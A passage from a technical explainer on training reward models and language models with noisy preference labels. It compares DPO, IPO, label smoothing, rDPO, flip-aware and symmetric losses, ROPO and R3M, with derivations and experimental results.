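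But IPO doesn't identify wrong labels. If a pair's only label is wrong, the model still multiplies the odds of the worse answer by 148. When the model strongly favors the answer that the label rejects, the squared loss even pushes it toward the label harder than the logistic loss does. IPO therefore limits the damage from memorizing a wrong choice but doesn't prevent the memorization. Azar and colleagues showed its advantage over DPO only on some illustrative examples. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither IPO nor DPO applies the drift penalty properly, because the comparisons don't cover all the answers the starting model can produce.

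### A guarantee for short training

If a network learns the shared pattern before the individual errors, it should tolerate many flipped labels as long as training stops before it memorizes them. Im and Li proved a version of this for DPO, IPO and related losses, in a setting simpler than open-ended chat. Every prompt belongs to one of two equally large groups, and there are only two possible responses, each a single token. The first response is preferred for prompts in one group, and the second for prompts in the other.

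The network represents each prompt as a list of d numbers, which Im and Li treat as a point on a sphere. The points in each group cluster around a central direction, and the two central directions must be far enough apart. Each label is flipped independently with probability ε. With N training comparisons, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) )

where γ measures how tightly each group clusters and O stands for an unspecified constant multiple. The share of new comparisons that the model orders wrongly, judged against unflipped labels, is then at most

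c × e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is another constant. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as N grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons makes the distance from one half about eight times smaller. The bound on errors depends on clustering, and tight clusters make it tiny. For d = 512, the exponential factor is 0.47 at γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing, but it falls to 0.06 at γ = 1/4 and 0.00004 at γ = 1/2. The bound can fail for an unlucky sample, with a probability of about 4/N.

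The proof covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it does not apply to a model that has trained long enough to memorize. The training time it covers is inversely proportional to β² and to the maximum curvature of the loss for positive margins. That curvature is ¼ for DPO and 2 for IPO, so with the same β and learning rate, the proof covers eight times as much training time for DPO as for IPO.

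A model can learn the right choices from well-separated data despite high flip rates because early training mainly follows averages. The model moves its boundary according to the difference between the average prompt labelled for one response and the average prompt labelled for the other. Random flips shrink this difference by the factor 1 − 2ε but do not change its expected direction. With enough data, the random error in the direction is small, and if the groups are tight and far apart, even a slightly tilted boundary separates them. For looser groups, Im and Li show that the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors.

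Im and Li tested the prediction by training all 8 billion parameters of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents who cannot communicate. The distance between the average representations of the two groups within each set was 5.1 for the safety statements and 18.3 for the trade statements. Im and Li flipped between 0 and 50 per cent of the training labels in steps of 5 points, trained for two passes through the data and averaged the results of ten runs.

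Accuracy on the trade statements stayed high until flip rates were higher, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost in a straight line. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and a third loss. Among the models, an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the groups more widely and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust. These results support the theory for simple two-way judgements, but preferences between long chatbot answers may not form two tight groups. The guarantee also covers only the order of the responses, so it would still hold if the flips had greatly weakened the learned preference.

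### The flat and steep parts of the noise curve

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how flipped labels affect generated text. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users helpfully. A larger reward model supplied the correct preferences, and the researchers introduced errors at rates from 5 to 50 per cent. They used the same reward model to count how often the DPO-trained model's output beat the starting model's.

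Below 30 per cent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45 per cent noise and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. Random flips, near-tie errors and errors from an imperfect reward model did similar harm at the same noise rate.

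In their abstract, Gao and colleagues mention only that a 10-point increase in noise can lower performance by 30 points. Later papers that repeat this figure alone, or cite the study only for high sensitivity to noise, as Im and Li do, leave out the flat part of the curve. That part matters because it includes the flip rate of about 0.20 implied by the retest of chatbot answers. The steep part begins where barely more labels are right than wrong. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the factor 1 − 2ε from 0.8 to 0.6, but raising ε from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces it from 0.2 to 0.

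The curve may have a different shape in other settings. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in three datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each. They tested the model trained on Skywork data on RewardBench, a separate test, and the other two on comparisons from the same source as their training data.

| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Skywork-Reward |
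|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% |

HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers, is the only dataset on which accuracy stays flat at first and then falls steeply as more labels are flipped. Accuracy falls at a steady rate on UltraFeedback, while on Skywork-Reward flipping the first 20 per cent of labels lowers accuracy more than flipping the next 20 per cent. The data may already contain errors before any labels are flipped, so the total noise rates are uncertain. A developer therefore cannot assume that 20 per cent noise is harmless for every reward model.

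### Which pairs a reward model struggles to fit

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 17,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF for several epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the loss on each pair after every epoch. They called most pairs "robust" because their loss was low and stable. "Non-robust" pairs had a high loss, and the model's predictions usually contradicted their labels. On "ambiguous" pairs, the loss fluctuated strongly and the model's predictions were close to random. The researchers read some of the ambiguous pairs and found many in which people would also struggle to tell the two responses apart.

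They then trained new reward models on different groups of pairs and used each to train a language model. The robust pairs made up half of the full dataset, and the language model based on them alone beat the one based on all the pairs. Reward models trained only on non-robust or ambiguous pairs performed much worse. As in the recommender study, the labels hardest to fit contributed least to useful predictions, at least on average.

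Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the model's own loss and did not verify which labels were wrong, so the experiment does not show that the discarded labels were mistakes. A pair can have a high loss because the annotator made a mistake, or because the preference depends on something the model has not yet learned to detect, such as a factual error in an otherwise fluent answer. Removing both kinds of pair can improve average performance while making the model worse at judging factual errors.

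### Early stopping, few epochs and regularization

The usual way to decide when to stop training is to set some comparisons aside and watch the model's accuracy on them. These comparisons contain wrong labels too, but uniform flips don't change which version of the model looks best on average. If each label is flipped with probability ε, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected measured accuracy of ε + *a*(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, true accuracies of 90 and 88 per cent appear as 74 and 72.8 per cent. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so detecting it takes roughly three times as many comparisons.

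Training for few epochs is a simpler way to limit memorization, because the model trains on each wrong label fewer times. Both methods can also keep the model from learning real exceptions. Suppose three of the ten choices of a long film in the earlier example reflect a genuine love of westerns, and the model has a weight for that genre. Because all three records push that weight in the same direction, the model fits the western choices after about 90 steps, compared with about 360 for isolated stray clicks. Stopping after 20 steps would preserve the preference for short films but lose the westerns, whereas stopping after 200 would keep both and still leave out the stray clicks. If the viewer had chosen only one western, the model would take as long to fit that choice as it takes to fit a stray click.

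Regularization can have a similar effect without the need to choose when to stop training. In the same example, adding a quarter of each weight's square to the loss holds the shared weight at about 2.2 and the separate weight of each wrong pair at about 1.4. The separate weights are too small to overturn the shared one, so the model never fits the wrong choices, however long it trains. Memorizing the ten errors would require ten large weights, which would add more to the penalty than the one shared weight that fits the other 90 choices.

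The evidence is mixed on whether regularization keeps deep networks from memorizing. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* found that some forms of regularization hindered memorization while preserving what networks learned from real data. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports that in the 2016 experiments with random labels, networks could usually still fit those labels very well with regularization switched on.

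In Gao and colleagues' tests, a larger β did not protect DPO from noisy preferences and sometimes lowered the win rate. This is less surprising given that β only rescales the margin, so the logistic loss still pushes the model to fit every label. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly hurt performance. The experiments don't show how much of the damage came from memorization, because flipped labels also weaken the shared pattern, and stronger regularization cannot restore the lost information.

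## How can training allow for a known share of wrong choices?

Early stopping and regularization limit memorization without using an estimate of how many choices are wrong. A developer who has such an estimate can build it into the loss. Most methods that do this assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that each choice then has the same probability ε of being recorded in reverse, whatever the options are. ε doesn't include the inconsistency that the formula already predicts for near ties.

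Suppose a viewer prefers film A to film B 90 per cent of the time, and the share of choices recorded wrongly, ε, is 0.2. The site will record A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of comparisons, and an ordinary model with enough data will learn 0.74. A correction should make the model learn 0.90 instead. It should also limit the effect of wrong labels when each pair has only one label. Few of the methods do both.

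### Label smoothing

The simplest change is to count each label as 1 − ε of a choice for the recorded option and ε of a choice for the other one:

−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m)

Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. It pulls the margin upwards with strength σ(−m) − ε, which reaches zero at

m = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

and turns negative beyond that point. The best margin is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2, so the margin on a pair with a single label no longer rises forever. But the limit is generous. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer by about a million, compared with 148 under IPO. If the label is wrong, the worse answer gets that advantage.

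Smoothing also does little to weaken the pull of a label that conflicts with the model's prediction. At a margin of −4 and ε = 0.2, the pull is 0.78 instead of 0.98. Smoothing also compresses preferences a second time instead of correcting for the flips. In the film example, it turns the recorded 74 per cent into 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 64 per cent. The score gap, which was 2.20 before the flips and 1.05 after them, falls to 0.59. The order of preference stays the same, so smoothing may still be useful as a form of regularization.

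### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that equals the ordinary loss on clean labels once it is averaged over the possible flips. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss, −ln σ(m), and ℓ*(m) for the corrected one. A flip changes the margin from m to −m, so the corrected loss has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible clean label:

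(1 − ε) ℓ*(m) + ε ℓ*(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε) ℓ*(−m) + ε ℓ*(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ*(−m) and leaves

ℓ*(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO (rDPO) uses this loss, which also works for reward models. If ε is 0.2 and the clean label has a margin of 2, the corrected loss is −0.54 when the recorded label is right and 2.79 when it has been flipped. The average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is 0.13, which is the ordinary loss on the clean label. In the film example, the corrected loss is smallest when the model predicts 0.90, the correct value.

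The correction makes every label, including the wrong ones, pull the model harder toward the choice it marks as preferred. The pull becomes σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), where m is the model's margin in favor of that choice and ε is the share of wrong labels. At ε = 0.2, this adds 1/3 to the ordinary pull, σ(−m). Right labels outnumber wrong ones, so the added pulls don't fully cancel, and the remainder restores the score gap that the wrong labels had shrunk.

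Correcting the loss for wrong labels increases the variance of training steps. For a pair with a given score gap, a label for A and a label for B pull the gap in opposite directions. The two pulls differ by 1 under the ordinary loss and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under the corrected loss. The randomness of the labels therefore contributes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much variance to each training step, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε keeps its variance bounded without moving its minimum, but this also shrinks the useful part of the pull by the same factor. Their analysis implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in learning simple rules.

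A more serious problem is that the corrected loss has no lower bound, which matters when the model can memorize the training pairs. As the margin on a pair grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero but the subtracted term keeps growing, so the corrected loss falls by ε/(1 − 2ε) per unit of margin. If each step equals the gradient in size, 1,000 steps bring the margin to 6.9 under the ordinary loss and past 333 under the corrected loss at ε = 0.2.

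Being unbiased doesn't prevent this, because the averaging argument assumes a margin fixed before the label is seen, and a model that memorizes sets its margin afterward. The same problem can occur even with repeated labels. If the viewer's records show A nine times out of ten and ε is 0.2, fitting the corrected loss would require a probability of (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.17, which no margin can produce. The theorems in *Provably Robust DPO* rule out runaway margins by assuming that the model's parameters and scores are bounded. For neural networks, the error bound also includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

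### Including the flips in the likelihood

A third loss asks how probable the recorded choice is when flips are possible:

−ln[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

A model that gives A a probability of 0.90 now predicts that the site will record A 74 per cent of the time, so it fits the data without compression. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which gives exactly this loss with ε = 0.05.

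The loss on a label is at most −ln ε, or 1.61 at ε = 0.2, however badly the label contradicts the model. Because the loss levels off as the contradiction grows, the label's pull on the model fades. The table lists the pull at ε = 0.2 alongside the pull under the sigmoid loss, which is 1/(1 + e^m) and doesn't depend on ε.

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss (rDPO) | Flip-aware likelihood | Sigmoid loss |
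|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the flip-aware likelihood in 2024 and derived label smoothing as an upper bound on the corresponding loss. They set the flip-aware loss itself aside as biased, because its average over the flips doesn't equal the clean loss. This bias matters less than it sounds, because a developer needs the loss to have its minimum in the right place, and with enough data it does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrived at the same loss, apart from a constant, by working out how flips distort the fitted scores and inverting the distortion. They call it URM when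 it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains a language model directly.

Its weakness is that the pull fades for any label that strongly contradicts the model, whether the label is a stray click or the viewer's only recorded western. A high ε also weakens the pull overall. The maximum is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and only 0.10 at ε = 0.4, so training slows unless the developer raises the learning rate. Wang and colleagues offer a version that rescales the loss to bring the maximum back to 1.

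The loss also doesn't stop memorization altogether. It never pushes the model away from a recorded choice, and its push toward that choice can weaken only after the shared pattern has made the choice look wrong. In the earlier example of 100 choices with ten stray clicks, the ordinary loss fits the stray clicks after about 360 steps, while the flip-aware likelihood with the correct ε of 0.1 fits them after about 600. A developer still has to stop training early to avoid fitting them, but has more time to do so.

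### Symmetric losses, which don't need ε

Some losses keep the right order without any estimate of the flip rate. They satisfy the symmetry condition

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for some constant K, which means that whatever a label costs at one margin, the reversed label costs K minus that amount. Averaging over flips then gives

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε (K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same for every margin m, random flips scale down every model's expected loss by the same factor and add the same constant. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest loss on noisy ones, for any flip rate ε below one half. The logistic loss doesn't meet this condition because the sum grows with the size of the margin.

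Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, applied three symmetric losses to preferences. The sigmoid loss is an S-shaped curve, the ramp loss is a straight slope with flat ends, and the "unhinged" loss is 1 − m. They also allowed different error rates for the two labels and proved that, for pairs, these are equivalent to a single rate, the weighted average of the two. For example, if the left option is the correct choice in 80 per cent of pairs and these are never mislabelled, while the other 20 per cent are mislabelled half the time, the equivalent single ε is 0.1. This equivalence doesn't cover errors that depend on the content of the options. If an annotator always prefers a particular chatbot's answers and those answers have a recognizable style, the model can learn that preference.

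The proof that the ranking is preserved considers each pair separately. It assumes that the better option wins more than half of its clean comparisons and that every pair can appear in the data. If people record A as better than B more than half the time, a suitable loss is smallest when A scores higher. All the common symmetric losses have this property. Nishimori and colleagues then show that a reward with the right order is enough to make the trained language model better, on average, than its starting point. This guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't cover the size of the improvement.

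A symmetric loss does not preserve the strength of a preference. In the film example, the expected sigmoid loss is 0.74 σ(−d) + 0.26 σ(d), where d is the score gap, and it keeps falling as d grows. The same would happen if the viewer chose A only 51 per cent of the time. A fully trained model would therefore treat a near tie and an overwhelming preference alike, and any remaining difference would come from regularization or early stopping. A language model trained this way could stop giving an answer that almost half of people prefer.

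Symmetric losses can also be hard to optimize. The sigmoid and ramp losses have little or no gradient on a pair that the model gets badly wrong, and they aren't convex, so training can settle on a poor solution. The unhinged loss is convex and has the same gradient at every margin, but it has no lower bound. Nishimori and colleagues compared the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better option. They drew labels for 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley-Terry formula, reversed a share of them, and trained an image network for 100 passes. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the network picked the larger digit.

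| Added flips | Logistic | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 77.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

The unhinged loss is as symmetric as the ramp and sigmoid losses, but its network started 12 points below the logistic one and only overtook it at a flip rate of 20 per cent, so symmetry alone evidently isn't enough. The ramp and sigmoid losses also have nearly flat regions where a contradicted label has little effect. The logistic network, meanwhile, had plenty of time to memorize over 100 passes.

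### Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO

Two further methods weight each pair by how plausible the model finds its label. Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, replaces the average loss with

−β′ ln( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

where a smaller β′ shifts more of the weight to labels that the model already finds plausible, and a very large β′ gives back ordinary DPO. At β′ = 1 the formula is the negative logarithm of the average σ(m), so over a full dataset it has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss.

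*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies a requirement from robust statistics that a wrong label's influence should vanish as its contradiction of the model's preference becomes extreme, a property called redescending. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, achieves this property by multiplying the usual DPO gradient of a flipped pair by σ(m)^γ, where m is the margin. With γ = 1 and m = −4, that factor is 0.018.

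Fujisawa and colleagues state that no existing method for training language models on preferences has the property. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, but not the flip-aware likelihood or the sigmoid loss, and under both of those a pair's pull fades to zero. Their conclusion about Dr. DPO is also doubtful, because differentiating the formula above gives each pair a pull proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m), which fades too when the average runs over many pairs.

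### Do the corrections help language models?

The most favourable result for rDPO comes from the paper that introduced it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive continuations of the openings of IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier's scores determined the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, reversed each label with probability 0.4 and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

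They also trained reward models on the same data and used reinforcement learning to optimize the language model. The average score was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, so smoothing helped the reward model although it had hurt DPO. The experiment suits rDPO unusually well because the researchers removed the near ties and the errors were exactly the uniform flips that rDPO assumes. Training also made only about 1.6 passes over the data, which gave margins little opportunity to grow very large.

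The results on human judgements conflict. Two teams trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's HH dialogue data and measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to a set of comparison answers. Nishimori and colleagues trained for one pass over 20,000 pairs, gave rDPO the true rate of added flips and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of each method and used GPT-5 as the judge. The teams also used different comparison answers, so the numbers are comparable only within each half of the table.

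| Loss | GPT-4o-mini judge, 0% flipped | GPT-4o-mini judge, 40% flipped | GPT-5 judge, 0% flipped | GPT-5 judge, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 84.3% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 70.9% |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO) | 84.4% | 79.7% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | – | – |
| Dr. DPO | – | – | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Flip-aware likelihood (UDPO) | – | – | 90.8% | 85.6% |

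With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, rDPO scored almost 15 points higher than DPO in one study but did not improve on it in Nishimori and colleagues' study. Differences in how the researchers tuned and trained the models may explain this. The flips lowered ordinary DPO's score by almost 16 points in the first study but by only 5 in Nishimori and colleagues' single pass, so rDPO had much less loss to recover there. Label smoothing hardly helped in either study.

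Each paper found its own method best or close to best, and some of the gains probably have little to do with wrong labels. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Nishimori and colleagues' sigmoid loss beat DPO by 3.0 points with no added flips and by 5.2 points with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Their significance tests used ten rounds of generated answers, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the model were trained again. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes the method's performance under heavy noise more modestly as "competitive or higher".

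The 2026 results for the flip-aware likelihood may also reflect more than noise correction. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarize Reddit posts without adding any flips, DPO won 72.2 per cent of comparisons, while rDPO won 85.9 and IPO 86.5. The original labels would have to contain many errors for noise correction to explain a gap of about 14 points. The losses also differ in how far they move the language model from its starting point, which may matter as much. Averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates, the flip-aware likelihood won 85.9 per cent of comparisons with Llama, compared with 85.3 for Dr. DPO and 84.7 for rDPO. With the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, it led by more, winning 79.4 per cent against 76.6 for Dr. DPO.

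Wang and colleagues tested reward models by having each one pick the best of 20 answers. The flip-aware likelihood raised the average win rate on the two datasets from 75.5 to 79.4 per cent with Llama and from 63.9 to 70.1 per cent with Qwen. The unbiased loss was less reliable. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model from 54.3 to 63.9 per cent but lowered that of a Llama model of the same size from 68.9 to 63.6 per cent.

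### Correcting noisy rewards during reinforcement learning

Errors can also enter after preference learning, when a program grades a model's answers one at a time. Models that learn mathematics often receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the grader makes mistakes in both directions. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use one rate, ρ⁺, for wrong answers that receive a reward and another, ρ⁻, for correct answers that don't. The two rates can't merge into one here, because a single answer has no partner to swap places with. If the model's true success rate is p, its average reward is

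ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p

The unbiased correction follows the same logic as rDPO. It replaces each observed reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which equals the true reward when averaged over the grader's errors.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, this correction has no effect. GRPO generates several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's standardization cancels both steps. The noise still weakens the training signal. If the grader rewards 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, the signal is about 30 per cent weaker than with a perfect grader on a problem that the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves 5 per cent of the time, the signal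 is about 55 per cent weaker, because most of the rewards then go to wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with a noisy grader still improves on the starting model but settles at a lower success rate than training with a perfect grader.

The correction does change training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. If the two rates are the same on every problem, the correction multiplies the training signal by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which is 1.43 in this example. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

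El Mansouri and colleagues tested their corrections first with artificial flips at known rates and then with existing reward models whose error rates they estimated from data. With the existing reward models, correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and up to 1.5 on programming. With artificial flips, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B did better than the same model trained on perfect rewards. Removing noise can't explain that advantage, and they suggest that the method also acts as a regularizer.

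### Where ε comes from and what a wrong value costs

Choices on a single pair aren't enough to estimate ε. A record of 74 per cent for A could come from a 90 per cent preference with ε = 0.2 or from a 74 per cent preference with no flips. Comparing different pairs can separate these cases. If people choose the wrong option 5 per cent of the time on the clearest pairs, ε is about 0.05. Chains of preferences also help, because a constant flip rate produces choice rates that Bradley-Terry scores alone can't reproduce. Both methods require data that include clear preferences and a model that scores the options well.

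Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, training a model with each of several values and checking it on comparisons left out of training. Accuracy on those comparisons may barely distinguish the values, because it depends only on the order of the options, which a wrong ε often leaves intact. The flip-aware likelihood of the left-out labels is more informative because it tests the predicted probabilities.

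Fujisawa and colleagues estimate ε from the model itself, without a set of clean labels. They assume that a well-trained model gives flipped labels a likelihood close to zero, so they can estimate the share of flipped labels from how much the average likelihood drops. This assumption is plausible for clear preferences. But when people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a flipped label still has a likelihood of at least 0.4, and the method can't distinguish it from an ordinary choice.

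A wrong value of ε mainly distorts the strength of the preferences. If the true flip rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, the unbiased loss and the flip-aware likelihood both multiply a probability's distance from one half by

(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′)

whereas label smoothing multiplies it by (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2ε′). For the viewer with a 90 per cent preference and a true flip rate of 0.2, the model learns the following probabilities with unlimited data.

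| Assumed flip rate | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss or flip-aware likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 (no finite gap) |

Assuming too low a rate of wrong choices leaves some of the compression in place, which is no worse than ordinary training. If the assumed rate is too high, training exaggerates the preference and soon makes it look certain. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating ε does no harm under the flip-aware likelihood, but they assume that the true preference is certain, so an infinite gap is correct rather than exaggerated.

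People's preferences are often far from certain, which can make a retest overstate ε. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and never slips. Asked twice, this person gives the same answer 68 per cent of the time, which is also the agreement rate in the retest of chatbot answers. The retest formula then gives an ε of 0.20. But the scores already account for all of this inconsistency, so the correct ε for the loss is zero. If a developer sets it to 0.2, the model learns a preference probability of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1 for A instead of the correct 0.8.

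The same danger arises when some pairs have more errors than others. Wang and colleagues suggest using a single ε at least as high as the flip rate on the worst pairs, again assuming that the true preferences are certain. If that rate is 0.4, this setting makes any preference look certain if people recorded it at least 60 per cent of the time, even on pairs where nobody made a mistake.

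## Can a learner tell which choices were mistakes?

Assuming a single flip rate for the whole dataset discounts careful answers as heavily as careless ones. Several methods try to avoid this by judging each choice separately. When each pair has only one label, these methods rely mostly on the model's own scores, which are learned from the same noisy choices.

### What one choice can reveal

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit that holds even if the learner knows the true scores. Suppose film A scores d above film B and the viewer chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, picking A with probability σ(d). The site then records the choice either correctly or in reverse, and the learner has to say which. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the best test calls the record reversed whenever it shows B. This test goes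 wrong exactly when the viewer really picked B, so the smallest possible error is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

That is 27 per cent at a gap of 1, 4.7 per cent at a gap of 3 and 0.7 per cent at a gap of 5.

Equal likelihood means that half of all records are reversed, far more than anyone expects in real data. With a flip rate of ε, the odds that a contradicting label is a flip are e^d × ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.2, the limit changes as follows.

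| Gap d | Smallest error, equal priors | Smallest error, ε = 0.2 | Chance that a contradicting label is a flip, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 97% |

With a flip rate ε of 0.2 and a score gap of 1, a label that contradicts the scores is still more likely to be a real choice than a flip. The best test therefore never flags a label, so it misses every flip and has an error rate of 20 per cent. Flagging reduces the error only when the gap exceeds ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at this flip rate.

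Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. With 100 pairs at a gap of 3, the best test under equal priors classifies all of them correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that gaps slightly larger than ln n are enough to recover all the flips among n comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, ln n is about 10. At that gap, a person would pick the worse option about once in 20,000 choices. Few preferences are that strong, and real learners also have to estimate the gaps.

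### Discarding or absorbing a suspect choice

The simplest response to a suspect choice is to leave it out. *ROPO* alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, usually the top 20 per cent, much as the truncated loss does for clicks. It also adds a sigmoid loss to the logistic one, with 14 times the weight. A label then affects training most when the margin is near zero, and only about 30 per cent as much at a margin of −4, so the model is slower to fit the labels it contradicts. In one test on summaries of Reddit posts, 60 per cent of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34 per cent in the top fifth by ordinary DPO loss.

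Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, which might be important. ROPO therefore has the model write new answers to that prompt, pairs each with one of the two original answers, and always labels the original as better. It adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training data. The labels are guesses, since the new answer may well be better.

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ROPO beat the reference summaries 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent for DPO. But ROPO also led by 79.0 to 63.0 per cent with no labels flipped. *ROPO* takes this as a sign that the original data contain many errors. The lead could equally come from the new pairs or the changed loss.

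A test of the separate parts on chatbot data makes the second explanation more plausible. With 40 per cent of the preferences flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3 per cent, filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but in this test changing the loss raised the win rate about twice as much.

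Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep suspect choices but absorb part of the contradiction. Their method, R3M, gives each choice its own shift δ, which it adds to the margin m before computing the loss. Each shift costs λ|δ|, so most of them stay at zero. The best shift has a simple formula:

δ = max( ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 )

With λ = 0.8, R3M shifts a label with a margin of −4 by 2.61, raising its margin to −1.39. A label with a margin of −10 gets a larger shift and also ends up at −1.39. The size of the logistic loss's gradient at that margin is exactly λ, so R3M in effect caps the size of the gradient from any single choice at λ. Unlike under the sigmoid loss, the gradient doesn't shrink as the contradiction grows.

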